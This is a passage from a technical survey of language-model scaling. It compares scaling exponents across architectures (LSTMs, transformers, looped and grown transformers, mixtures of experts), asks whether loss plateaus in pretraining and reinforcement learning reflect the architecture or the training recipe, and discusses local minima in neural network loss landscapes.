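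*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) analyzes the inside of the model, so its result is a better candidate for a limit of the architecture. Karpowicz treats the model's parts as competing sources of knowledge and proves that, when they contest the same fact, no way of combining them can have four desirable properties at once, including truthfulness and claiming no more confidence than the parts support. He also finds excess confidence in a simplified transformer that adds up its parts' scores and converts the total into probabilities with a softmax. But recurrent and hybrid language models usually end with the same softmax, so this problem may not be specific to transformers. Karpowicz also says that the result does not prove that every model or query must fail, and that an overconfident answer may still be correct.

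A few of the limits that Mohsin and colleagues list are specific to the transformer. One is that softmax spreads attention over all visible tokens. For one token among n to get half of the attention when the others have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by about ln n. Another design might avoid this, but the required gap grows very slowly, from about 7 for a thousand tokens to about 14 for a million.

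## Whether a different architecture improves faster with compute

A design can beat the transformer by reaching the same loss with less compute, even if it computes nothing new. If it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, a developer can match it by training a transformer with that many times more compute. If the factor grows with the budget, the transformer needs an increasingly large multiple of the new design's compute to keep up.

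### How a saving grows

Suppose an old design and a new one share the same floor E:

L_old = E + A_old · C^(−γ_old)

L_new = E + A_new · C^(−γ_new)

They reach the same loss when their reducible losses are equal. The compute multiplier M is the old design's compute at that loss divided by the new design's. Solving for it gives

M = (A_old / A_new)^(1/γ_new) · C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

where C is the old design's compute. With equal exponents, the power of C is zero and the saving never changes. If the new exponent is 40% larger, the power is about 0.29 and the saving nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If it is only 5% larger, each tenfold increase raises the saving by about 12%.

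None of this holds if the floors differ. A new design with a higher floor would lose its advantage at large enough budgets, no matter how good its exponent was. One with a lower floor would eventually reach losses that the old design could not match at any budget, so M would become infinite.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The transformer seems to have had a better scaling exponent than the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard recurrent design before 2017. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Assuming a loss floor of 1.9 for both, they fitted an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss (the loss above that floor) of 3.4, and 29 times as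 much to reach 2.5.

Later changes to the transformer affected the scaling exponent much less. Gundlach and colleagues also trained an early-style transformer, with the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of the first models. Its exponent was 0.089, which they call nearly identical to the modern transformer's 0.093.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published language models, that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on small models, all the changes they tested together reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of only 7.9. (Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so testing changes one at a time exaggerates their total effect.) But when they extrapolated their fitted curves to about 10²² operations, a typical large training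 budget in 2023, the total reduction grew to a factor of 3,360.

Two changes whose savings grow with scale account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms so that multiplied savings can be added. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. Splitting compute better between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022, contributes a factor of 3.7, but this is a change to the training recipe rather than the architecture.

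The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations. Gundlach and colleagues used a one-layer LSTM because two layers did worse at every size, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The LSTM's training signal also reached back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have held it back. On the other hand, every text was only 128 tokens long, and transformers have their greatest advantage over LSTMs on long texts.

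The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, because Droppo and Elibol had already found in 2021 that transformers improved faster than LSTMs on speech. The result contradicts the broad claim that exponents depend only on the data. It is less of a problem for Liu and Gore's theory that exponents are fixed within a class of designs, because that theory assumes a stack of many similar layers and the LSTM has only one.

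A growing advantage is easy to miss in small experiments. When extended to less compute, the two fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ operations, far below the range Gundlach and colleagues fitted, so anyone comparing the designs at that scale would have seen no reason to switch.

The choice of baseline can also make progress look faster than it is. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent transformers would seem to gain 63% in efficiency every year relative to LSTMs, just because compute budgets keep rising. The same models would show no yearly gain relative to an ordinary transformer.

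### Growing a transformer during training

Chen and colleagues looked for a better scaling exponent among transformers. They divided the stack of blocks into three roughly equal parts: a prelude, a core that can run more than once, and a coda that produces the output. They then tested two changes, separately and together.

One is a boundary operator, a small step before each pass through the core and again before the coda. It replaces the current vector h with

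Norm(h) + α·e

where Norm rescales the vector to a standard size, e is the output of the prelude and α is a fixed weight. In a standard transformer, each block adds its result to a running total. The total grows with depth, so later blocks change it by a smaller and smaller fraction and may end up doing almost nothing. Rescaling the total lets later blocks have more effect, and adding e supplies the input again.

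The other change is to grow the model during training. It starts with two passes through the core and switches to four somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. The extra passes can reuse the core's weights, which makes the model a looped transformer, or use copies of those weights that then train separately.

For each design, Chen and colleagues searched separately for the best settings at a small size, the best amount of data per parameter, and a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger. They then trained models at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and worked out how much compute a standard transformer would need to match them.

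| Change to the standard transformer | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ | Multiplier at 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two passes with separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator, growth with shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Boundary operator, growth with separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Adding layers gave a constant saving, while the savings from the other changes grew. When Chen and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed and only widened the models, the boundary operator's saving stopped growing with scale, which supports the explanation about depth.

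Chen and colleagues checked the fitted curve by training a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, eight times the largest budget used in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than the curve predicted. The model also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 22 benchmark tasks, using about a twentieth of the compute. Most of that saving must come from better data and training methods since 2020, because the fitted curves imply that, at this budget, a standard transformer would need only 1.8 times as much compute to match the grown design. They project that this multiplier will reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, which they describe as the budget of a modern pretraining run.

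The large run tests only one of the two curves. Chen and colleagues report no results for a standard transformer trained with the same amount of compute, so even the figure of 1.8 depends on extrapolating the standard transformer's losses.

A small difference in exponents is also enough to raise the multiplier from 1.8 to 2.7. The multiplier grows by a factor of 1.5 while compute grows by a factor of about 8,000, so the power of C in the formula is ln 1.5 / ln 8,000, or about 0.045. The new exponent therefore needs to be only about 5% larger than the old one. The fitted exponents are consistent with this, at 0.1146 for the new and 0.1095 for the old on educational web pages, and 0.1168 and 0.1113 on general web text.

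### Studies of looping that disagree

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, looping did little by itself. A model that ran its core twice with shared weights had a multiplier of about 1.26 at 10²⁰ operations, almost the same as the boundary operator without looping. Other researchers have found looping clearly better or clearly worse than that, largely because they held different things constant in their comparisons.

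*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same data. The looped models did better, and one with 1.3 billion parameters achieved up to 87.5% of the quality of an ordinary transformer twice its size. But every extra loop uses more compute, so this comparison favours looping. It shows that looping is a good way to save memory, but doesn't show whether it is the best use of training compute.

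Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fixed the compute instead. All their models ran 20 layers, but the looped ones ran some layers two, four or eight times and so had fewer distinct layers. Across 116 training runs, more looping always meant a higher loss. They summarized the cost with an effective number of parameters,

N_once + r^0.46 · N_rec

where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec counts those in the loop and r is the number of passes. Running a block four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks (4^0.46) but costs as much compute as four. The disadvantage hardly shrank with scale. At about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment, the four-pass model's loss was still 0.061 higher.

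The number of layers outside the loop may explain part of the disagreement. Schwethelm and colleagues always used four such layers. When Chen and colleagues kept five and enlarged only the loop, their looped model fell behind the standard transformer at the largest budgets. The looped model did better when they enlarged all three parts of the network together.

Another possible explanation is that looped models lose because they have fewer parameters. *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, describes a way to avoid this with a mixture of experts. The model runs the middle half of its layers twice. To offset the extra compute, the researchers made its vectors narrower, then added experts to restore the number of parameters. In one pair of models, the width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 and the number of experts per layer rose from 192 to 288. The two models differed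 by no more than about 4% in compute per token, total parameters and the memory needed to process a text.

With these budgets matched, the looped model needed 7% to 10% less compute than the unlooped model at 10²⁰ operations and 15% to 18% less at 10²¹. Its fitted exponent was 0.250, against 0.237 for the unlooped model. Wang cited this looped model. Other settings changed along with the looping, so the result supports only the whole combination. The data and base model are private, which makes the result hard for others to repeat.

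### Can anyone measure a 5% difference?

The two studies that found growing savings both rely on exponents that differ by about 5%. Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of almost the same size between early and modern transformers (0.089 and 0.093) but treated the exponents as equal. If that gap is real, the saving from modern components would be about 2.2 times as large at 10²⁵ operations as at 10¹⁷.

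Chen and colleagues have good evidence for the gap. They measured the multiplier's rise from 1.30 to 1.55 by comparing trained models at the same loss, so it doesn't depend on an assumed floor. They also found a similar gap on two collections of text. On general web text the gap was 0.0055, and the standard error of each slope was below 0.001.

But a standard error describes only how well the points fit a line, and badly chosen settings can change the line's slope, as happened when Chen and colleagues reused the standard transformer's settings for the boundary operator. Using the same learning rate at every size had the opposite effect. It worsened the standard transformer's results most, which made the looped and grown models look better than they were. They also kept the batch size (the amount of text processed between updates) fixed, so they don't know whether changing it with scale would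 help some designs more than others.

The evidence for growth alone is weaker than it looks in the table. Adding growth to the two-pass network raised the multiplier from 1.09 to 1.16, or about 6%. This effect may well be real, but it is not much bigger than that of an ordinary tuning decision, such as changing the amount of data per parameter, which moved the estimated compute by up to 5%.

Fitting a separate floor for each design causes another problem, because a higher floor can make the exponent look better. In Schwethelm and colleagues' fits, combining the exponents for size and data gives γ of about 0.143 for the looped model with eight passes and 0.129 for the model without looping. By that measure, the looped model improves 10% faster, but its loss was higher at every budget, and its fitted floor was 1.69, compared with 1.56 for the other model. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that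 their data only weakly constrain the separate exponents, and they compare the losses directly instead.

Extrapolation makes these problems worse. At 10²² operations, less than five times its largest training budget, *SMELT* projects a saving of 20% to 24%. The 95% intervals reach zero for two of the three groups of models, and one runs from 0% to 51%. Chen and colleagues project to 10²⁵ operations, about 8,000 times their largest run.

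Comparing exponents from different studies can't settle the question either. Standard transformers had an exponent of 0.093 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, 0.111 in Chen and colleagues' and about 0.15 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The studies differ in their data, tokens and fitted floors, and these differences change the exponent by many times more than 5%. For the same reason, none of these exponents is a clean test of the 1/6 in Liu and Gore's theory.

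Chen and colleagues probably found savings that grow with compute within the budgets they tested, but their evidence doesn't show how long the growth continues. In the transformer family, a multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵ is plausible, but so is one that stops growing near 1.8.

### Mixtures of experts

The mixture of experts is the most widely used change to the transformer, and researchers disagree about whether the factor by which it reduces compute grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a constant factor of about two. But Krajewski and colleagues, in a 2024 study summarized by Chen and colleagues, predicted that the advantage over ordinary transformers would grow with the compute budget, and grow further if developers also chose the best size for each expert.

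Both could be right, because the answer depends on how developers add experts as they scale. In the formula that the SMELT researchers fitted, the part of the loss due to limited model size is

A · (1 − S)^b / F^a

Here F is the compute per token and S is roughly the share of the parameters that a token does not use. If S stays the same at every scale, the experts change only the coefficient, so they reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor. If developers keep adding experts so that 1 − S shrinks as a power of compute, the coefficient shrinks too. The loss then falls with a larger exponent, and the reduction in compute grows with scale.

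Adding experts had a larger effect than looping in these experiments. For an unlooped model with about 200 million active parameters, raising S from 85% to 95% roughly tripled the total number of parameters at nearly the same compute per token, and the loss fell from 1.945 to 1.874. Looping the smaller of these models lowered its loss by only 0.019. The extra experts take up memory, though, which limits how many developers can add. The SMELT fit also excludes models that use all their parameters, because one formula couldn't describe both kinds of model well. Its exponents therefore can't show how mixtures of experts scale relative to ordinary transformers.

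### When the design matches the data

Larger differences in scaling appear when a network's layout matches the structure of its data. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with convolutional networks on artificial languages. Every sentence comes from a tree. The symbol at the top expands into a fixed number of symbols by one of m rules, each new symbol expands in the same way, and the symbols at the bottom are the words. The network has to predict the last word of a sentence from all the words before it.

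To do this well, a network has to work out the hidden tree from correlations between words. The squared correlation between two symbols falls by a factor of m with each link on the path between them. The noise in squared correlations is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so each extra link multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

A convolutional network applies the same small window at every position, so it can use what it learns in one part of a sentence in all the others. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted that this would give it access to stronger correlations and that its loss would fall faster than a transformer's as the number of examples grew, and their experimental results matched the prediction.

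The theory is about the number of examples, not compute. The trees also suit convolution unusually well because every branch divides in the same way. In real sentences, related words can be next to each other or far apart, and attention can connect them at any distance.

Wang cites a similar result from physics, a 2026 study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way, and building this rule into the network changed the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute. Nobody knows of an equally exact rule for language, though ordinary text may have some structure that a new design could exploit just as effectively.

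These results fit a weaker version of the view that architecture changes only the constants. Designs that handle data similarly have similar exponents, but designs that handle it very differently may not. The boundary operator could be an exception within the transformer family, because it seems to change how much a network gains from depth, which is one of the three mechanisms in Liu and Gore's theory.

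### What counts as changing the architecture

Most of the recent gains come from changes within the transformer family, partly because these are the easiest to test. A boundary operator adds a normalization and a vector addition to a network that researchers already know how to train, so they can keep nearly everything else the same. A wholly new design needs its own training recipe at every size. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took many years to find good scaling rules for transformers, and that another architecture might need a similar effort before anyone could compare the two fairly.

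Under the strict definition of a fixed architecture, only the size and number of blocks may change, so the boundary operator, looping and the mixture of experts all count as new designs. If their savings do grow with compute, a fixed transformer falls further behind as the budget grows, although it could still have the same floor.

It is harder to say whether growth is a change to the architecture or to the training recipe. Chen and colleagues also grew plain transformers, without the boundary operator, by copying their blocks partway through training, and the exponent improved by about as much. The finished network is a deeper standard transformer, so a strictly fixed transformer architecture can also get this improvement if the growth schedule counts as part of the recipe.

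All of these models are still transformers in the loose sense, so their gains are improvements within that family. Among the comparisons on ordinary text, the move from recurrent networks to transformers is the only change of family that greatly improved the exponent.

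## Whether measured performance limits belong to the architecture or to the training

When a transformer's loss stops falling, either the architecture or the training recipe could be responsible. An architecture's own limit is the lowest loss it can reach with any recipe at all. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write this as

L*(N, U) = inf L(N, U; h)

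where N is the number of parameters, U is the number of distinct training tokens, and inf means the lowest value over all recipes h. Nobody can try every recipe, so an experiment can show only that the limit is no higher than the best loss so far. Two large studies have estimated where performance levels off, one for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning. In both, a change of recipe moved the limit.

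### Pretraining on a fixed supply of text

The compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained transformers of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, one seven-thousandth of the amount used to train Chinchilla.

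With the usual recipe, adding compute eventually made performance worse. After too many passes over the same text, a model overfitted, meaning it memorised that text and got worse at predicting new text. Larger models overfitted too, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

The remedy was stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep reinforcing it. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes separately for each model size, and the two largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Loss then fell steadily with size:

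L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Under this law, even an infinitely large transformer trained on these tokens would have a loss of 3.43, which could naturally be read as the best the architecture can do with so little text.

Kim and colleagues got the loss below 3.43 by averaging the predictions of several models, a method called ensembling. Each model had 300 million parameters, and they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. The models made partly different mistakes, some of which cancelled out in the average. Three models were enough to beat 3.43. As the number of models K grew, the loss approached a floor of 3.34, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/K. Doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay made each model overfit more but lowered the ensemble's floor to 3.27.

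| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembling | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |
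| One 300-million-parameter model distilled from eight | 3.36 | Measured |

### A small model below the floor

An ensemble is arguably a different design, because its networks never exchange information, so averaging alone doesn't show that an ordinary transformer can get below 3.43. The last row of the table shows that one can, through distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the output of existing models (its teachers). Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed nine parts of this text with one part of the original, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for a model of that size trained directly on the original text with well-tuned weight decay.

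The student had the same architecture as the models used to fit the law, yet it did better than the law predicted for a model of infinite size. A small transformer's weights can therefore be set to beat the architecture's supposed limit, though ordinary training had not found such a setting. Training the student took more compute, but the limit of 3.43 was meant to hold regardless of compute. The student's teachers had learned from the same 200 million tokens, so they gave it no extra information about language.

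Even one teacher was enough to reach the loss floor. A 300-million-parameter teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.43. A student trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, so the original text was essential.

In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues also trained ten models together as one network to improve their joint prediction. This lowered the loss by only 0.02 compared with a single model, whereas averaging eight separately trained models had lowered it by 0.25. If that difference holds with matched settings, most of the benefit of an ensemble comes from training its members separately, since the finished networks do the same kind of computation either way. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that could explain this. According to the theory, when several clues would each give the right answer, a single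 network tends to learn one and neglect the rest, while separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. The experiments don't show whether the single network is at a local optimum.

The floor of 3.43 is uncertain. Kim and colleagues fitted three constants to only four model sizes, and their largest model had 16 layers while the next largest had 24, so the two differed in shape as well as size. New random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02, but Kim and colleagues still advise readers to treat all their floors as rough estimates. The student's loss is more certain because it was measured, and it is about 0.1 lower than the fitted law gives for the largest single model.

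All these models are tiny by current standards. In a test closer to commercial practice, Kim and colleagues trained an existing three-billion-parameter model further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on the same four billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens.

### Later recipes

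Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) showed how much a plateau can depend on training settings. Their paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, extends the usual scaling law with a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P·R·N/U, where R is the number of repeat passes over the text. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the coefficient P by about 70%.

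They kept such settings the same at every model size, however, and Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that this creates a false limit. With fixed settings and 100 million tokens of text, the loss fell to 3.35 at a compute budget of 10¹⁹ operations, then rose as the budget grew. Baron and colleagues worked out how weight decay and learning rate should change with model size, the amount of data and the number of passes over it, and they also allowed ensembles. These changes lowered the loss to 3.27 at the same budget and below 3.20 at ten times the budget. Adjusting the settings without ensembling only postponed the rise. In the best combination, model size and the number of passes soon stopped growing, and nearly all further compute went into training more ensemble members.

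Weak training settings can also make a rival method look better than it is. Earlier studies had reported that text diffusion models, which learn by filling in masked words, beat ordinary language models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. The diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The diffusion model's large advantage disappeared, though the ordinary model may not be better, because the diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss.

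Xu and colleagues then added the masking to ordinary training, so their model was also trained to predict the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss to 3.317, from 3.347 for a model with carefully tuned weight decay. The gain is small, but it means that the earlier tuning had not reached the architecture's limit either.

### A ceiling in reinforcement learning

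In reinforcement learning, researchers often measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that give a correct answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor) to study how the pass rate grows with training. In most experiments they trained a transformer with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

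R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of compute C. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. As C grows, C_mid/C shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches A, the fitted ceiling. For ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommended, A was 0.61, B was 1.92 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. On this curve, the model makes 79% of its total gain in about the first 5,000 GPU-hours and 97% in the first 16,000.

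The most striking change in A came from numerical precision. One group of chips generated the model's attempts while another, running different software, updated its weights. Rounding therefore gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training method uses the ratio of these probabilities, which makes it sensitive to small errors. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise, 32-bit arithmetic for the last layer on both groups of chips, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same architecture, model size and training problems.

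Replacing the formula that turns successes and failures into weight updates also raised A, as did ignoring problems on which all 16 attempts had the same result. Other choices, such as how to average over attempts and how to rescale the rewards, mainly affected speed. Generating new attempts continuously, instead of in alternating phases, made training much faster and changed A only slightly.

Design choices don't divide cleanly into those that change the performance ceiling, A, and those that change only how fast training approaches it. Khatri and colleagues tested most choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours because their early recipes became unstable after that, so the early estimates of A come from short sections of the training curve. Once they had combined the best choices, they undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had nearly the same A, within their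 error margin of 0.02. Even removing the 32-bit arithmetic made little difference at this model size. The 32-bit arithmetic had a large effect on the early recipe probably because it prevented an instability that the other improvements also prevented.

### Bigger models and longer answers

Other changes to ScaleRL raised A further.

| Version of ScaleRL | A | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion parameters, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
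| More attempts per update (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer chains of thought | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Two of these versions start slowly. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the model with longer chains of thought has made 18% of its total gain, compared with 79% for the standard version. A developer who stopped there could easily have rejected the change that led to the higher ceiling.

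The larger model, Scout, had the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Part of the limit of 0.61 therefore came from the model rather than the reinforcement learning recipe. Scout is also a mixture of experts and had different pretraining, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size, architecture and pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 follow-up, suggests that pretraining matters a great deal. It reports that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning. In models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data for the fit, pretraining loss also predicted the fitted ceiling.

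The same paper warns that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to flatten out. Khatri and colleagues did have one such run, of 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65, while a power law fitted to the same half predicted 1.0. Most runs end much earlier. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), several groups now use a formula with no ceiling, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles:

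R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b sets the slope. The formula must fail at high enough compute, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, but it fits the middle of the curve well. In mathematics, the formula's predictions and the sigmoid's were both reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting. Both were less reliable for coding and planning.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a better score can come from faster learning or a change in how researchers measure performance, rather than from a higher performance ceiling.

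### From a levelling curve to a ceiling

In both studies, researchers passed an apparent limit without replacing the transformer. A performance curve that levels off therefore reflects a combination of architecture, size, data and training recipe, and is weak evidence that the architecture limited progress. The same is true when a rival architecture, such as a recurrent network, levels off early.

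But these results don't rule out a performance limit set by the transformer architecture itself. A better training recipe lowers the known upper bound on the architecture's best loss but doesn't show how much further the loss could fall. Neither study trained a rival architecture with the improved recipe. Ensembling and distillation don't depend on attention, so a hybrid or recurrent network might gain just as much from them and end up with a lower loss than the transformer. The studies also measured average loss and pass rates on mathematics problems, which are weak evidence about the tasks that a transformer probably can't compute in one forward pass.

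The limits in the pretraining study may also matter less when text is plentiful. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated each recipe to unlimited text. The loss floors were all between 1.89 and 1.96, and the exponents were all 0.23 or 0.24. If these fits are right, the best recipe improves the coefficient, so it needs about a fifth of the text that the usual one does at every scale, but its floor and exponent are about the same.

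### Fitted floors and the entropy of text

Kim and colleagues note that if each recipe became a perfect predictor with unlimited text and compute, they would all share the same floor, the entropy of text. One way to check is to compare the fitted floors with other estimates of that entropy. The last column converts the floors from nats per token to bits per character, assuming four to five characters per token.

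| Fit | Floor (nats per token) | Approximate bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| Liu and Gore | 1.76 to 1.79 | 0.51 to 0.65 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.89 to 1.96 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.306 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess a text letter by letter and counting their guesses. He put it between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters. Modern language models see far longer contexts, so the true value for them should be lower. The first three rows of the table are plausible by this standard, but Shannon's range can't confirm them because it is wide and the fits used different texts and tokens.

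The last row is very different, although Xu and colleagues took their text from the same collection as Kim and colleagues. They used a formula in which extra text helps a large model more than a small one, as it did in their experiments, whereas in the usual formula it helps both equally. On Kim and colleagues' published results, the new formula's typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.040 for the usual one. It also better predicted losses for 400 million tokens from experiments with less text.

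A formula that fits well at 400 million tokens can still be wrong at much larger scales. For an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used for Chinchilla, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 1.2, or roughly 0.4 bits per character. Kimi-K2-Base, the best model in the comparison of public models described earlier, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. It seems likely that the formula's predicted loss is too low, though real models may instead be that far from their limit.

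Training a better model can rule out an estimated loss floor that is too high, but not one that is too low. The fitted floors in the table differ by more than 1.6 nats per token, so comparing them with the entropy of text couldn't reveal whether the transformer architecture itself adds 0.1 nats to the lowest possible loss. A difference of 0.1 nats is more than Chinchilla would gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

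## Whether training gets stuck below what the architecture allows

Even if a transformer could reach the best possible loss with the right weights, training might never find them. The usual worry is that training stops at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

### Slopes, saddles and basins

The loss at each setting of the weights can be thought of as the height at one position in a landscape. Gradient descent, the basic training method, starts at a random position, measures only the slope there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. Language model training estimates the slope from one batch of text at a time, so the steps are noisy.

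Descent can stop where the ground is level. A level point is a local minimum if nowhere nearby is lower, and a saddle point if the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. A basin is a hollow with higher ground all around it. The global minimum is the lowest point overall, and a local minimum is called bad if it is higher than the global minimum.

Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by v and then by w, and should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. Its loss is (vw − 1)². At v = w = 0, the slope is zero and the loss is 1. This is a saddle point, because raising both weights lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. The only local minima are the points where vw = 1, and the loss there is zero.

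*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides a trained network's error into three parts. Representation error is what remains with the best possible weights. Optimization error is the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest possible training loss. Generalization error comes from the difference between the training data and new data. Bad minima affect only the optimization error, some of which may come from stopping training too early.

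### Networks with no bad minima

In 2016 Kenji Kawaguchi proved that deep linear networks, in which every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, have no bad local minima. The result holds for squared error and any number of layers, provided that no input variable is a fixed combination of the other inputs and no output variable is a fixed combination of the other outputs.

Saddle points remain, and with three or more layers some are extremely flat. For example, the loss (uvw − 1)², with one weight per layer, has no curvature where all three weights are zero, so gradient descent can take a long time to move away from that point.

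Nobody uses deep linear networks for language, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by a single matrix. Practical networks put a nonlinear function between the matrices, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Small networks that get stuck

With ReLUs, bad minima are common in small networks. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" of the same form. Each network adds up the outputs of k units, and each unit computes max(0, w·x) from the input x and its own weights w. The student would match the teacher exactly if it had the same weights, so any remaining loss is a failure of training. Safran and Shamir calculated the loss over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data could not cause this failure.

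"Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks" proves that networks with 6 to 20 hidden neurons can have local minima with loss above zero, even when zero loss is achievable. For each size, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it stopped well above zero loss, then used arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to prove that a true local minimum lay within two millionths of that point. Larger networks got stuck more often.

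*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) shows that in a bad minimum, some of the student's units point in the opposite direction to the teacher's. The other units adjust to cancel part of the error, which removes the slope that would have turned the reversed units around. The final loss therefore settles at one of several distinct levels, depending on how many units are reversed.

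Training reaches the global minimum much more often when the student is slightly wider than the teacher. With a 17-unit teacher, 13% of 10,000 runs reached it when the student also had 17 units, 59% when it had 18 and 99.6% when it had 19. The 99.6% figure is uncertain, because a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper gives only 77.5% for 19 units. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima with two extra units in any network they tried, up to 20 units.

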